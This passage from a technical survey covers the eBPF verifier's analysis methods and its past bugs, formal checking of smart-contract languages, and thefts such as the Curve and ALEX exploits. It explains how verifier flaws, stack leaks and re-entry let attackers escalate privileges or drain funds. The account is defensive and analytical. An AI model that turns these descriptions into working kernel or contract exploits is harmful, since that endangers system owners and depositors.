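The method had trouble with loops in which another value changed irregularly. The verifier no longer tracked the counter's exact value, so it had to allow for an exit after every iteration, each with a different value in the other register. Zingerman added a count of the remaining iterations to suppress the false exits, but the verifier then had to process such loops one iteration at a time again. In a test on 6,705 programs, 382 required processing more than 10,000 instructions, and the prototype cut that number by more than half for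 89 of them. It also rejected 38 programs that the existing verifier accepted.

### PREVAIL merges the paths

Instead of following paths separately, a verifier can merge their states wherever the paths meet. *Simple and Precise Static Analysis of Untrusted Linux Kernel Extensions* (Gershuni et al., 2019) presents PREVAIL, a polynomial-time eBPF verifier that does this using abstract interpretation. If a register is between 0 and 3 on one path and equals 10 on another, PREVAIL continues with a single range from 0 to 10. For twenty tests, it then performs twenty merges instead of following a million paths.

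Merging introduces combinations of register values that no run can produce. Suppose a program reads either bytes 0 to 3 or bytes 100 to 103 of a buffer. Its "start" and "end" registers hold 0 and 4 on one path and 100 and 104 on the other. After merging, "start" ranges from 0 to 100 and "end" from 4 to 104, which would allow a read of 104 bytes. PREVAIL avoids this by also recording limits on the difference between two registers, here that "end" minus "start" is 4. Such limits cannot express the relationship in the stack-trace program described earlier, where the offset and the length add up to 800.

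PREVAIL handles a loop by merging the state at the end of each round into the state at the start. If a range keeps growing, PREVAIL widens it straight to the largest possible range, then uses the loop's own test to narrow it again. The analysis ends when another round would change nothing, so a loop with 10,000 iterations need not take longer to check than one with 100.

SeaHorn, a program analysis project whose members helped develop PREVAIL, reported in 2019 that PREVAIL checked each of 192 programs from Linux, Cilium and other real projects in under five seconds and proved all but one safe. Gershuni reports that PREVAIL wrongly rejected no more programs than the Linux verifier did.

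These programs are a limited test of how much more PREVAIL could accept, because most already passed the Linux verifier. In *Performance evaluation of the Linux kernel eBPF verifier*, Derri, Lawall and Lazri (2025) tested 144 of the 192 on several versions of Linux. The 2018 version accepted 143 and Linux 6.10 accepted all 144, while the latest version of PREVAIL accepted 140, three fewer than its 2019 version. PREVAIL was generally slower on these programs and used more memory, but it was faster on a program with two string comparisons written as loops, which has many paths.

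Merging can also erase the record of whether a register holds an address or a number. Gershuni writes in a note on a change to PREVAIL's code that PREVAIL rejects one looping test program for this reason.

Linux's developers considered PREVAIL in 2019 and kept their own design. Cree gave several reasons in the LWN discussion and believed that the other developers broadly agreed:

- PREVAIL's method could record differences between registers or the remainders needed for alignment checks, but it was not clear how to record both at once.
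- An analysis that has stopped changing doesn't show that the program will stop, since a program can go round forever within the final ranges. Cree found no adequate explanation in the paper of how to check this.
- The Linux verifier also looks for some weaknesses related to speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions before it knows whether they are needed. Cree doubted that PREVAIL's method could cover these checks.
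- PREVAIL used a great deal of memory.

Cree was more interested in the paper's suggestion that a program outside the kernel could supply a safety proof for the kernel to check. Microsoft took a different approach for Windows, where PREVAIL checks eBPF programs outside the kernel, according to FOSDEM's *Performance evaluation of the Linux kernel eBPF verifier*.

### What false rejections cost developers

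In *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2025) searched the histories of three eBPF projects, Cilium, Aya and Katran, for changes that developers had made so that the verifier would accept their programs. They found 72 and confirmed that the original program was safe in every case. In 27 of these changes, developers had split or simplified a program to fit the verifier's limits. Other changes got the compiler to generate instructions that the verifier could analyse, or rearranged code so that the verifier could keep track of a value.

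The paper's main example is BMC, an eBPF program that speeds up the data store Memcached by answering some requests inside the kernel. The design needs two programs, one for incoming packets and one for outgoing packets, but its developers had to split them into seven. The seven programs have to pass data to one another through maps, which can slow them down. The developers also had to cap the size of the data BMC handles, because loops over longer packets exceeded the limit. Linux has since raised the limit.

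Jia and colleagues were arguing for Rex, their own replacement for the verifier, and looked only for workarounds. Their count shows what kinds of work false rejections cause, but not how often the verifier is wrong when it rejects a program.

Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, collected rejections of all kinds from Stack Overflow, GitHub and the kernel's tests, and reproduced 235 of them. The program had a bug in 191 cases. The source code was correct in the other 44, of which 18 needed a fix in the compiler, 14 in the system's configuration and 12 in the verifier. The kernel's tests include programs written to be rejected, so these proportions may not match what developers see in daily work.

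The same study found that the error message does little to show how to repair the program. It names the instruction where the verifier stopped, although the program may have lost the necessary proof much earlier. In 47% of the cases the error code was EINVAL, which means only "invalid argument". The most common message, which reports a memory access through a plain number, had nine causes across 28 cases.

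One of these programs calculates the address of a packet's UDP header from either an IPv4 or an IPv6 header, compares it with the packet's end, and reads the port number. The verifier rejected the read even though it came just after a correct bounds check. Earlier in the program, the compiler had combined the two cases so that on one path the register that should have held a packet address held the number 40. The fix was to make the compiler produce different instructions without changing the program's logic.

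Zheng and colleagues built a tool, bpfix, that searches the verifier's log for the point where the proof was lost. They tested whether its reports helped language models repair 75 rejected programs. One model, Qwen3.6 27B, repaired 22 at the first attempt when given the raw log and 38 when given the bpfix report instead.

Developers have also asked for a copy of the verifier that runs outside the kernel and could give better messages. Starovoitov replied to one suggestion in 2019 that the kernel's version changes too fast for a copy to keep up and relies on information from all over the kernel. In May 2026 Zingerman proposed improving the kernel's own messages for programs that exhaust the budget. The verifier would list the chains of function calls where it did the most work and summarise how the registers differed between visits.

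## Proving what a contract will do, and the losses the proofs did not prevent

A contract can stop after ten steps, cost exactly what a checker predicted, and still pay the wrong person. Such mistakes often matter most to people with money in the contract. To rule them out, someone has to state the right outcome, and a machine or a mathematician has to prove that the program always produces it.

### Turning an escrow contract into a formula

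An escrow contract holds a buyer's money until the buyer and seller have settled their business. Suppose a buyer has deposited 100 coins under these rules:

1. If there is a dispute, an arbiter chooses a refund r, any whole number from 0 to 100. The contract pays the arbiter a fee of 2 coins and then pays the buyer r.
2. The contract pays whatever is left to the seller.

We want to check that the contract can make every payment in full, which means its balance must never fall below zero. To translate the contract into a formula, we give the balance a new name each time it changes. Let d be 1 if there is a dispute and 0 otherwise.

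- d = 0 or d = 1
- 0 ≤ r ≤ 100
- b₀ = 100
- b₁ = b₀ − 2 if d = 1, and b₁ = b₀ if d = 0
- b₂ = b₁ − r if d = 1, and b₂ = b₁ if d = 0
- b₁ < 0 or b₂ < 0

The first five lines describe every possible run of the contract, and the last line states the opposite of the property. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver is a program that searches for values that satisfy all six lines. Such values would describe a run in which a payment fails. If none exist, the property holds in every run.

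Here it would find, for example, d = 1 and r = 99, which give b₁ = 98 and b₂ = −1. The author forgot the fee when setting the refund limit. With a limit of 98, the last line could hold only if 98 − r were negative, which contradicts r ≤ 98. The solver would then report that no solution exists for any possible refund.

The translation works because no statement can run twice. A loop would need a new name for the balance in every round, so without a limit on the rounds, the formula would have no fixed length. The escrow formula also uses only addition, subtraction and comparison of whole numbers, for which known algorithms always reach an answer. Formulas that can multiply unknown whole numbers together have no such guarantee, because they can express Hilbert's tenth problem, which no algorithm can solve.

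The corrected contract could still be wrong. If the programmer had swapped the two parties, so that the seller received the refund and the buyer received the rest, the balances would be the same and the solver would again find no solution. To catch that mistake, the programmer would have to check a second property, that the buyer receives r in a dispute. The solver's answer does not show that this property is missing.

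### Marlowe

Marlowe, a language for financial contracts on the Cardano blockchain, comes with a check for the first of these properties. *Efficient Static Analysis of Marlowe Contracts* (Lamela Seijas, Smith and Thompson, 2020) describes a contract as a tree built from five constructs. `Pay` moves money, `If` chooses between two branches, and `Let` stores a value. `When` waits for someone to make a deposit, make a choice or report that a condition holds. `Close` returns the remaining money to the owners of the contract's accounts.

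Only `When` can pause a contract, and every `When` has a deadline and a branch to follow if nobody acts in time, so every contract has a fixed lifetime and no money can stay locked in it forever. Each `When` accepts at most one input, so the deepest nesting of `When`s limits the number of inputs. The checker can therefore calculate the size of the formula it needs from the contract, whereas tools for general-purpose languages often need somebody to choose how many loop iterations to examine.

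If an account holds too little for a payment, Marlowe pays whatever the account holds. In the faulty escrow, a buyer owed a refund of 99 coins would receive 98, and the seller would receive nothing. The contract's author can discover this problem before publishing it. According to the documentation from IOHK, the company that developed Marlowe, the checker sends the formula to Z3, an SMT solver from Microsoft, and shows the author an example of how a payment could fail.

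In principle this question has an answer for every Marlowe contract, because the inputs are bounded whole numbers and the language does not allow multiplication by arbitrary variables. The difficulty is time. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. Lamela Seijas and colleagues measured the checker on a laptop before and after a major redesign:

| Contract | Length in characters | Before | After |
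|---|---|---|---|
| Rent, 4 months | 1,109 | 3 h 22 min | 0.01 s |
| Bond, 6 months | 1,103 | 9 h 50 min | 0.01 s |
| Auction, 2 participants | 3,399 | 4 min 45 s | 0.03 s |
| Auction, 4 participants | 4,747,361 | no result | 1 h 6 min |
| Auction, 5 participants | 413,784,559 | no result | no result |

The old checker followed the way Marlowe runs a contract much more closely, while the new one considers only runs in which a payment could fail. Both skip `Close`, because the researchers proved in Isabelle, a proof assistant, that `Close` never causes a failed payment. The auction with five people still cannot be checked, because its tree must list the possible sequences of events and grows much faster than the number of participants.

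The check covers one property that Marlowe's designers chose. In 2020 Lamela Seijas and colleagues planned to let contract writers add their own properties, but had not yet done so. The escrow contract would therefore have passed the check even with the buyer and seller swapped.

### Pact

Pact, the contract language of the Kadena blockchain, lets programmers write their own properties beside the code. Kadena's manual page *Property validation* explains that the checker replaces each function call with the body of the called function, combines the result with the properties into a formula, and gives that formula to Z3. Programmers can also state a rule about stored data, such as "no balance is negative". The checker then assumes that the rule holds for the data already in the table and tries to prove that every function preserves it.

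The manual's main example is a function that transfers money between two accounts. It checks that the sender has signed and has enough money, reads both balances, and writes the two new ones. At first the only property being checked is that the sender must authorise the transfer, and the function passes.

The author then adds the rule that no balance may be negative. Z3 finds a violation when the amount is −1 and the recipient's account is empty. Transferring a negative amount takes money from the recipient, who has not signed anything. The new rule does not forbid theft itself, and Z3 finds this one only because the recipient's account might be empty.

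The function passes again once negative amounts are forbidden. A third property requires the total of all balances to stay the same, and Z3 finds another violation, in which the sender and the recipient are the same person. If Alice has 50 coins and sends 10 to herself, the function reads her balance as 50 both times, writes 40, and then overwrites it with 60. Both errors were in the code from the start, but Z3 reported each one only after somebody wrote the property that it broke.

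Authors can also get the property itself wrong. Kadena's manual recommends `(>= 0 (column-delta accounts 'balance))` to require that the total in a column only ever increases. In Pact the operator comes first, so this requires 0 to be at least as large as the change, and a contract that passes can never increase the total.

A property can also be trivially true. Pact's ordinary properties apply only to transactions that succeed, so a function that always fails satisfies all of them. Kadena's *Releases* shows that version 3.3 began to report properties that hold only for this reason. Programmers can also state when a function must succeed.

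Pact does not guarantee an answer for any property a programmer asks it to check. Properties can be hard to prove or disprove because they may multiply variables or refer to every row of a table, and since version 3.0 the checker has stopped each Z3 query after one second. It handles lists only up to a bounded size.

The company behind Kadena closed in October 2025, citing market conditions (The Block, *Kadena winds down operations, KDA token drops 60%*, 2025), but miners could keep the blockchain running without it. Volunteers took over the software and started their own version of the network on 8 November (NewReleases, *github kda-community/chainweb-node 3.0*). Their 2026 release upgraded the network to Pact 5.4.1 (NewReleases, *github kda-community/chainweb-node 3.2*), so the language is still in use.

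The future of Pact's property checker is less clear. Kadena's *Pact v5-alpha* notes listed a "New Formal Verification system", but the launch announcement, *Major Milestone Unlocked* (2025), did not mention it among the new features.

### Simplicity

Simplicity's designer relied on proofs that people write and a machine checks. The official definition of the language is written in Coq, and the part that defines the core language fits in an appendix to O'Connor's paper. A programmer can state in Coq what a program should compute and then prove that it does.

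A proof about a tiny program can check every possible input. O'Connor's half-adder, which adds two bits, has only four. The SHA-256 step has 2⁷⁶⁸, so O'Connor had to use general reasoning to prove that the Simplicity version matches a reference definition. Another project had already proved that the version in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, matches the same definition. Together, the two proofs would show that the Simplicity and OpenSSL versions agree.

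It is always possible to compute bounds on the resources a Simplicity program will use. Questions about the program's results are also decidable in principle, because every type has finitely many values and a machine could try them all. In practice, somebody has to find a proof, and they may not find one in a reasonable time.

In July 2026 Blockstream's *Welcome to the New Simplicity* presented Simplicity as ready for finance. It listed lending, inheritance and two-party escrow among the applications people were building, and promised that developers could read a proof that a contract "does exactly what it claims". That promise is unusually easy to keep for SHA-256, because the program can be compared with a published standard. A new lending contract has no such standard, so its developers must write the specification themselves, and they can make the same kinds of mistake there as in the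 code.

### The ALEX thefts

ALEX runs an exchange on Stacks, with contracts written in Clarity. In June 2025 a thief drained several of its pools. Unchained put the loss at about $8.3 million, including 8.4 million of Stacks' own coins. Halborn, a security company, noted that estimates of the loss ranged from $8.3 million to $16.18 million. ALEX promised to repay its users in full.

The cause is also in dispute. ALEX let users list new tokens on the exchange once its contract had verified certain facts about each token. In a statement that ForkLog quotes, ALEX blamed a flaw in this verification, which it called "an on-chain limitation on Stacks". Stacks Foundation's *Statement Regarding ALEX Incident on June 6th, 2025* rejected that description. When accepting a new token, ALEX's contract had relied on a function that reports whether a block contains a given transaction. The function does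 not report whether the transaction succeeded, and blocks also contain failed transactions.

On this account, the contract's error concerned a fact from outside the contract. A proof might not have helped. A proof that assumed every transaction in a block had succeeded would have gone through without protecting anyone. Without that assumption, the proof would have failed and exposed the gap.

Halborn argues that the root cause was a failure of access control in ALEX's vault, because listing a token gave that token's contract permissions over the vault. That would be a missing specification, because nobody had required that a newly listed token be unable to access other people's money. The two explanations are compatible, since one concerns how the hostile token got onto the exchange and the other what it could do there, and neither involves Clarity's ban on recursion.

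ALEX had already lost $4.3 million in May 2024 in a theft that it linked to the North Korean hacking group Lazarus, according to Unchained. That link doesn't show which part of the system failed, so the theft is weak evidence about the language.

No contract can verify who holds the keys, which is another outside fact. Runtime Verification, a company that sells formal verification, describes two thefts from other systems in 2026. In one, a single key protected $292 million. In the other, thieves spent weeks deceiving the people who had to approve transactions, and took $285 million. A contract that checks signatures correctly will still accept one from a signer who has been tricked.

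### Curve and the Vyper compiler

Vyper is a language for Ethereum contracts that resembles Python but forbids recursion and unbounded loops. Curve, a large exchange, used it for its pools. In July 2023, several attackers exploited a fault in the Vyper compiler to steal an estimated $70 million, according to *Explained* (Behnke, 2023). Friendly hackers used the same fault to rescue part of the money, which reduced the loss to about $52 million.

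The thefts depended on re-entry. When an Ethereum contract pays another contract, the recipient's code runs before the payer continues, and that code can call the payer again. If the payer has not yet updated its records, the second call uses the old balances. A programmer can prevent this by updating the records before paying. Where that is impractical, the contract needs a lock that blocks new calls until the current one has finished.

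Vyper has such a lock built in. The programmer writes `@nonreentrant` and a lock name above a function, and functions marked with the same name are supposed to share one lock. According to the post-mortem by Vyper's developers, the compiler in versions 0.2.15 to 0.3.0 ignored the name and gave each function its own lock. A function still could not re-enter itself, but while it was waiting, another function that should have been locked could run. OtterSec, a security company, examined a Curve pool's compiled code during the attack and found that the functions for adding and removing money tested locks in different places in storage.

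The developers introduced the fault while fixing an earlier one. Two previous versions of Vyper had put locks where they could overlap with a contract's own data in storage, and the developers withdrew both. In the next version, they moved the code that assigns storage to locks and lost the check for whether a name already had a lock. Vyper had no test in which one function called another that shared its lock.

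The developers fixed the fault about four months later, in version 0.3.1. They made two changes, describing the problem as wasted storage in one and adding the missing test in the other. They did not realise that contracts already in use were at risk, so they did not warn the affected projects. A published contract keeps its old compiled code, so the Curve pools stayed vulnerable for another 20 months.

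The guards in Curve's source code were correct, but proving that would not have protected the money, because Ethereum runs the compiled code. Clarity avoids this risk because nodes interpret its source directly. Simplicity's proofs can apply to the code that nodes run, so they need not depend on the compiler.

### Which bugs the restrictions remove

Defenders of restricted languages answer that these languages have made whole classes of bug impossible. Blockstream says re-entry, logic errors and runaway gas costs all arose because nobody could prove the code safe before release, and argues that Simplicity makes such proofs possible.

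The argument for restricting the language is strong for re-entry. A Simplicity program cannot call another program, so there is nothing to re-enter, and Clarity rejects calls that would re-enter a contract. Curve's losses are consistent with this, because Vyper allowed the dangerous calls and relied on its compiler to insert a guard. Clarity also cancels a transaction if a calculation overflows. Simplicity gives weaker protection against overflow. O'Connor's half-adder returns two bits, so the sum always fits, but a programmer can still discard one of them. A checker can find logic errors, by contrast, only by comparing the program with a correct specification.

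Unrestricted languages can use solvers too. Solidity has a built-in checker that tries to prove the conditions programmers write in their code. Solidity's *SMTChecker and Formal Verification* warns that the checker may leave properties of large contracts unsolved or raise false alarms. For properties such as Marlowe's, a restricted language can guarantee an answer, given enough time and memory.

Actual losses support part of the defenders' case. OpenZeppelin (2026), which audits contracts, reviewed security incidents from 2025 and still listed re-entry and overflow, so these bugs had not disappeared from contracts in general. It also listed rounding errors, missing input checks, faulty business logic and transfers to oneself, which is the mistake in Pact's example. A ban on unbounded loops prevents none of these. The largest theft in the review, $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit, came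 from a compromised wallet.

A list of incidents cannot show whether contracts written in restricted languages lose less money. Solidity contracts hold far more money than Clarity contracts and attract more thieves, so Clarity would have fewer incidents even if its restrictions had no effect. A fair comparison would compare losses per dollar held among contracts that do similar jobs, and would count losses from compiler faults and stolen keys separately.

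## Errors in the checker

Thieves emptied Curve's pools through an error in the compiler, even though the pools' source code was correct. A checker is also a program and can contain errors, and Linux repeats very little of its checker's work. Huang, Sampson and colleagues explain in *SoK* (2025), a survey of memory safety in eBPF, that a program the verifier accepts runs with the kernel's privileges and without further memory checks. Helpers don't recheck their arguments, because the verifier should already have checked them. If the verifier wrongly approves a single write, the program's author may be able to change any data in the kernel and take over the machine.

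Linux has general defences against memory errors, such as loading the kernel at a random address, but Huang and colleagues report that their example programs got past all of those in use. Researchers have also designed barriers specifically for eBPF. One of these, SafeBPF, adjusts every address a program uses to fall inside a permitted region. This slows programs down, and a program can still pass a bad argument to a helper, whose code runs outside the barrier.

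Some processors can use memory protection keys, a hardware feature, to restrict access to parts of memory. In February 2026, a developer proposed using this feature for eBPF. Alden (2026) reported in *No hardware memory isolation for BPF programs* that few people responded and that the proposal seemed unlikely to succeed in its original form.

### How many errors, and where

The verifier had more than 22,000 lines of code in Linux 6.11, 11 times as many as in its first version. Part of the growth came from new features, such as support for one new kind of loop, which added 595 lines in 2023.

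The testing service syzbot looks for kernel bugs by fuzzing, which means running many machine-generated programs and watching for faults. Huang and colleagues count 325 memory errors that it had found in eBPF since January 2016, 169 of them from 2023 onwards. Of those 169, 45 were still unfixed. Only three parts of the kernel had more bugs. Syzbot found each of the 325 with a program that the verifier had accepted, but the count covers all of eBPF, including code that the verifier never examines. The count also depends on how hard people look for bugs, so the rise since 2023 doesn't prove that the code has got worse.

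Huang and colleagues examined 85 syzbot reports and 17 CVEs (entries in a public catalogue of security flaws) from 2024, each with a program that reproduced the error. In some cases, the verifier made the appropriate check but produced a wrong result.

In other cases, the necessary check did not exist. CVE-2021-4204, an older example, involved a helper that takes back a block of memory the kernel has lent to a program. The helper's declaration specified an address but not the usual length, so the verifier could not check the size and accepted an address beyond the end of the block.

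The remaining errors were in components that the verifier does not check, such as the helpers' code. One helper looks up an entry in a table of network devices and returns it without checking that it has been initialised. A program that uses an uninitialised entry may read whatever the entry's memory held before.

A more recent list, *Ebpf* on the vulnerability-tracking site vuln.today, includes nine kernel flaws dated 16 to 25 September 2026. Five were in the verifier. Two others were in the kernel compiler that turns bytecode into machine code for RISC-V and LoongArch processors. The verifier checks bytecode before the kernel compiles it, so it cannot detect errors that the compiler introduces.

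### Wrong conclusions about a value

The verifier used each of a register's 64-bit and 32-bit ranges to narrow the other. In 2021 Daniel Borkmann, one of eBPF's maintainers, corrected a mistake (CVE-2021-31440) in this step.

Suppose a program tests that a 64-bit number is at least 1, and then that its lower 32 bits are at most 1. The verifier treated any number of at least 1 as having lower bits of at least 1, so it recorded their value as exactly 1. But 4,294,967,296 passes both tests, and its lower 32 bits are 0, because in binary it is a 1 followed by thirty-two 0s. Borkmann's fix applies the full number's limits to the lower bits only if the smallest and largest possible values both fit in 32 bits. The developers had already made the same correction for signed numbers.

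Lopez Jaimez (2024) concludes in *Lessons from the buzz*, a talk about testing the verifier at Google, that an error of 1 is enough for an attacker to gain root privileges. In the talk's example, CVE-2024-41003, the error began on a path that no run could take. A program compared a register with a constant it could never equal, because a bit known to be 1 in the register was 0 in the constant.

The verifier analysed the "equal" outcome even though it was impossible. It combined the known bits of the two numbers and stored the meaningless result in a temporary record of the constant, then used the same record for the "not equal" outcome. The altered constant happened to match the register's upper limit, so the verifier concluded that the register could not be at its limit. It lowered the limit by 1 to 2,147,483,646, although the register could hold 2,147,483,647. Analysing impossible paths,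 which had caused false rejections in Cilium, caused a false acceptance here.

Another error came from treating bitwise AND and OR alike. If a register holds either 0 or −1 and the program combines it with a constant, the verifier may follow the two cases separately. When the register holds 0, the result of an AND is always 0. The verifier used the same rule for OR, although 0 OR 5 is 5. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-31413* (2026), it therefore recorded 0 when the register held the constant, and a program could use the difference to reach memory outside a map.

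In September 2026, a verifier flaw reported by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini received the number CVE-2026-98041. A valid pointer is never zero, so if a program contains the instruction "jump if this pointer is not zero", the verifier can safely skip the path where the program does not jump. It also skipped that path when the instruction compared only the pointer's lower 32 bits with zero. Those bits are all 0 at one address in every 4 GiB of memory. At such an address, the program does not jump and runs instructions that the verifier has not checked under those conditions. Zingerman's fix adds seven lines that make the verifier treat the result of a 32-bit comparison as unknown.

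### Errors in pruning

State pruning only saves time, but mistakes in it can let unsafe programs through. Developers added it in September 2014, three days after the first verifier code, according to a timeline in the slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference. In June 2019 they added the "precise" marks. CVE-2023-2163 was a bug in the code for these marks that went unnoticed for about four years.

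The part of the program that matters is short:

```
1: if r6 <= r9 goto 3
2: r6 = 0
3: use r6 to calculate an address
```

The verifier reached instruction 1 by two paths. On the path it followed first, r9 was 0, so r6 was always 0 at instruction 3. Because the comparison is unsigned, r6 was either already 0 or greater than 0, in which case instruction 2 set it to 0. The verifier correctly found this path safe.

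On the other path, r9 was a very large number, so almost any value of r6 would pass the test and reach instruction 3 unchanged. The verifier compared this state with the one it had saved at instruction 1, which allowed any value of r6. The values of r9 differed, but r9 had no "precise" mark, so the verifier ignored the difference and skipped the path. It had recorded that r6 would be 0 at instruction 3, but in the reported program r6 was 1,024.

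The mark was missing because the verifier's backward search skipped comparisons. It marked r6, which affects the address, but not r9, although the comparison with r9 determines which values r6 can have. After Borkmann's fix, the search marks both registers in a comparison if either needs a mark. The verifier, which had accepted the reported program after processing 36 instructions, now processes 49 and rejects it.

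Lopez Jaimez and colleagues found the error with Buzzer, a fuzzer that looks for unsafe programs that the verifier accepts. Buzzer generates random jumps and arithmetic, then has the program write a value to a map at a calculated position. If the value is not in the map afterward, the program has probably written it somewhere else. Lopez Jaimez doubted that anyone reading the code would have spotted the mistake. He suggested in 2024 that pruning might remain a good source of vulnerabilities, though the team had not yet found another like it.

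At least three turned up in 2026:

- CVE-2026-43009 was another missing mark. Some instructions store a new value in memory and load the old one into a register at the same time. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-43009* (2026), the backward search treated them as ordinary stores, so it failed to mark the stack slot that the old value came from.
- CVE-2026-53081 concerned registers that the verifier records as another register plus a constant. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-53081* explains that the verifier matched the registers' identifiers inconsistently when it compared two states, so it could find them equivalent when they were not.
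- CVE-2026-90217 concerned iterators, objects with which a program steps through a series of items. The verifier did not compare the pointer types of two iterators, so a state with a trusted one could appear to cover a state with an untrusted one. vuln.today dates the affected kernels from Linux 6.7.

A verifier without pruning could not have had these errors, but it would reject the program with nineteen successive tests. The developers can't remove pruning without causing the verifier to reject programs that people already use.

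### Closing eBPF to ordinary users

Users without special privileges could once load some types of eBPF program. Since Linux 5.16, the kernel has blocked this by default, though an administrator can still allow it. Pawan Gupta, whose October 2021 patch made the change, cited speculative execution attacks as the reason and said that many Linux distributions had already done the same. Loading a program now normally requires root privileges or CAP_BPF, a narrower permission introduced in Linux 5.8.

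The new default also changed how people respond to errors in the verifier. In July 2025 a researcher using the name Van1sh reported eleven flaws in eBPF, one of which reportedly let any user become root by defeating state pruning. According to Solar Designer (2025), in *Linux kernel*, discussion on a mailing list for distributions' security teams concluded that the default setting removes the exposure completely. Solar Designer asked whether any distribution still let unprivileged users load programs by default, and nobody said theirs did. Solar Designer therefore considered it not very important to fix the flaws one by one. The list had received only summaries, so the discussion does not establish that all eleven flaws were real.

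Red Hat used similar reasoning when it rated CVE-2026-53081 as only "Moderate", because its Enterprise Linux lets nobody but root use eBPF.

With these responses, Linux no longer relies on the verifier alone to stop malicious code. A sound verifier would let the kernel safely run any program it accepted without knowing who wrote it, even one from a hostile stranger.

Errors in the verifier still matter, because an attacker may gain control of a process or container that has CAP_BPF. The holder of that permission can load programs but is not supposed to control the whole machine. If the verifier wrongly accepts a malicious program, the attacker can use it to take that control. Huang and colleagues add that some vendors continue to depend on unprivileged eBPF because it makes their products easier to deploy.

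The eBPF Foundation, which supports the technology's development, commissioned the security company NCC Group to audit the verifier's code. The audit treats the verifier as one important tool in a security model that also includes privilege rules. Linux Foundation's *Threat Model and Independent Verifier Audit Examine the Security of eBPF* reports that the auditors found the eBPF community highly effective at identifying bugs and efficient at fixing them. The praise for fixing seems too generous because the syzbot figures include 45 unfixed bugs, although some of them may lie outside the verifier.

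The foundation has since arranged another expert review. Mulligan's *Strengthening eBPF Security* says the foundation also supports work on tools that detect memory errors while compiled eBPF programs run. During testing, such tools could reveal that the checker has wrongly accepted a program, before an attacker finds the mistake.

### The same errors in other checkers

PREVAIL merges paths instead of pruning them, so it cannot have an error like CVE-2023-2163, but it has mishandled 32-bit instructions. A 32-bit addition or subtraction sets the upper half of its result to 0, which corrupts an address. OpenCVE (2026) records that, before version 0.2.4, PREVAIL accepted programs that used these operations on a register holding an address. It treated the result as an address a short distance from the old one, when it might be in an unrelated part of memory. The entry, published in September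 2026, rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10. The flaw concerns systems that use PREVAIL, such as eBPF for Windows, and not Linux, which has its own verifier.

In a proof assistant, one wrongly accepted function can prove every statement. Tan and Forster (2025) give the shortest example, a function called `boom`. Its type promises to turn any number into a proof of False, the statement that has no proof, and its whole definition is

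`boom n = boom n`

The function never has to deliver the proof, because it never finishes. Rocq rejects it unless the user switches off the termination check.

Two errors let functions that never terminate through even with the check switched on, until Rocq 9.2.0 fixed them. NVD's *CVE-2026-72703* describes one, which affected functions that call one another. The checker looks for parameters that stay the same from call to call, but it examined only the calls that each function made to itself. If each function called only the others, the checker had no calls to examine and treated every parameter as unchanged. A parameter could then grow while the checker still counted it as part of the original input. A user could use such functions to construct a number that equals its own successor. This is the contradiction that Turner derived from `loop`, and every other false statement follows from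 it.

According to Red Hat's record, the flaw goes back to version 8.20, when Rocq was still called Coq. The false proof needs no added assumptions or unsafe settings. Rocq's command for listing a proof's assumptions reports none, so a reader who used it to decide whether to trust the proof would have had no warning.

The other error involved a function that passes itself as an argument to a second function, which calls it on a value that isn't smaller. If the second function is not recursive, Rocq expands the second function's definition, finds the call and rejects the program. Red Hat's report explains that Rocq did not track such calls when the second function was itself recursive. This made it possible to define a statement equivalent to its own negation.

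The Coq project keeps a public list of critical bugs since version 8.0, including some that remain unfixed. The definitions that trigger these bugs are strange, so a mathematician trying to prove a true theorem is unlikely to trigger one by accident. The risk is greater for a reader who accepts proofs from strangers, who can look for such definitions on purpose.

### Harmful programs that the verifier accepts correctly

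Some harmful programs break none of the verifier's rules, so even a verifier with no errors would accept them. *HEIMDALL* (Dasu, Santra and colleagues, 2026) describes nine classes of bug that the verifier misses, most of which break none of its rules.

The HEIMDALL tool has a language model translate an eBPF program from C into Rust, a language with stricter rules about types and memory. A solver then searches for a run in which the two versions behave differently. If it finds one, either the translation is wrong or the original has a bug that the Rust version lacks. For 109 of 115 programs, the tool proved the translation equivalent to the original, excluding runs that trigger certain known kinds of bug in the C version. It also exposed nine bugs in programs that people use, and developers have fixed eight of them.

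The eBPF program bashreadline reports the commands that people type into a shell. It sends an 84-byte record for each command, with 4 bytes for the process number and 80 for the text. After a short command such as `ls`, most of the record contains leftover stack data, including kernel addresses. Dasu and colleagues used these addresses to locate the kernel in memory, which defeats the random placement that Linux uses to make attacks harder.

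The verifier normally prevents programs from passing on stack memory they haven't written. By design, it exempts programs with a certain tracing privilege, and the programmer is responsible for filling in the data.

The program filetop, which reports file activity, called a helper to copy a file name into a buffer. It set the copy length to 4,096 bytes, the buffer's capacity, instead of the length of the name. The verifier accepted the call because the write stayed within the buffer. The helper copied the name and then up to four kilobytes of neighbouring kernel memory, which the program made available outside the kernel. The verifier could not have inferred the correct length because the bytecode does not show where the name ends.

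BMC, the Memcached accelerator, has a bug that comes from mixing up two sets of return codes. A program attached to incoming packets returns 2 to let a packet through, but a program attached to outgoing packets returns 2 to have the kernel drop it. Two of BMC's outgoing programs returned 2 in some cases where the packet should have passed. The verifier accepts any whole number as the return value of these programs, so it did not catch the mistake. The bug remains unfixed, and the project has been inactive since 2021.

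The code that gathers statistics in Katran, Meta's system for spreading traffic among servers, contained a common mistake. It used `=`, which assigns a value, instead of `==`, which compares two values. The program therefore overwrote the protocol number it was supposed to test, and the test succeeded whenever the new number was not zero.

The most frequent fault was using a buffer without checking whether the read that fills it had succeeded. Helpers that read memory can fail, but the verifier does not require programs to check a helper's result. Dasu and colleagues found 137 such unchecked results.

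These errors are easier to catch in source code, which contains names and types that compilation removes. In bytecode, BMC's return code is just the number 2. In the Rust versions, HEIMDALL requires each program to use the codes for its own kind of packet, and the Rust compiler rejects a record with missing fields. These rules apply whatever the program is for. HEIMDALL has no description of what the author wanted, so it cannot check whether a program does its intended job.

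## Proving the checker correct and checking supplied proofs

Many of the verifier's errors involved recording a range or tnum that left out a number the register could hold. The verifier updates these records with a separate routine for each kind of instruction, so researchers can try to prove the routines correct one at a time. Such proofs reduce the risk of accepting an unsafe program, but a correct verifier would still reject the safe program with the 800-byte buffer. To get programs like that accepted, other researchers have moved the search for a proof outside the kernel, so the kernel only has to check the proof.

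### What a correct routine must cover

Let f be an instruction that combines two numbers, such as addition, and let g be the verifier's routine for it, which combines two descriptions. The routine is sound if, for all descriptions a and b,
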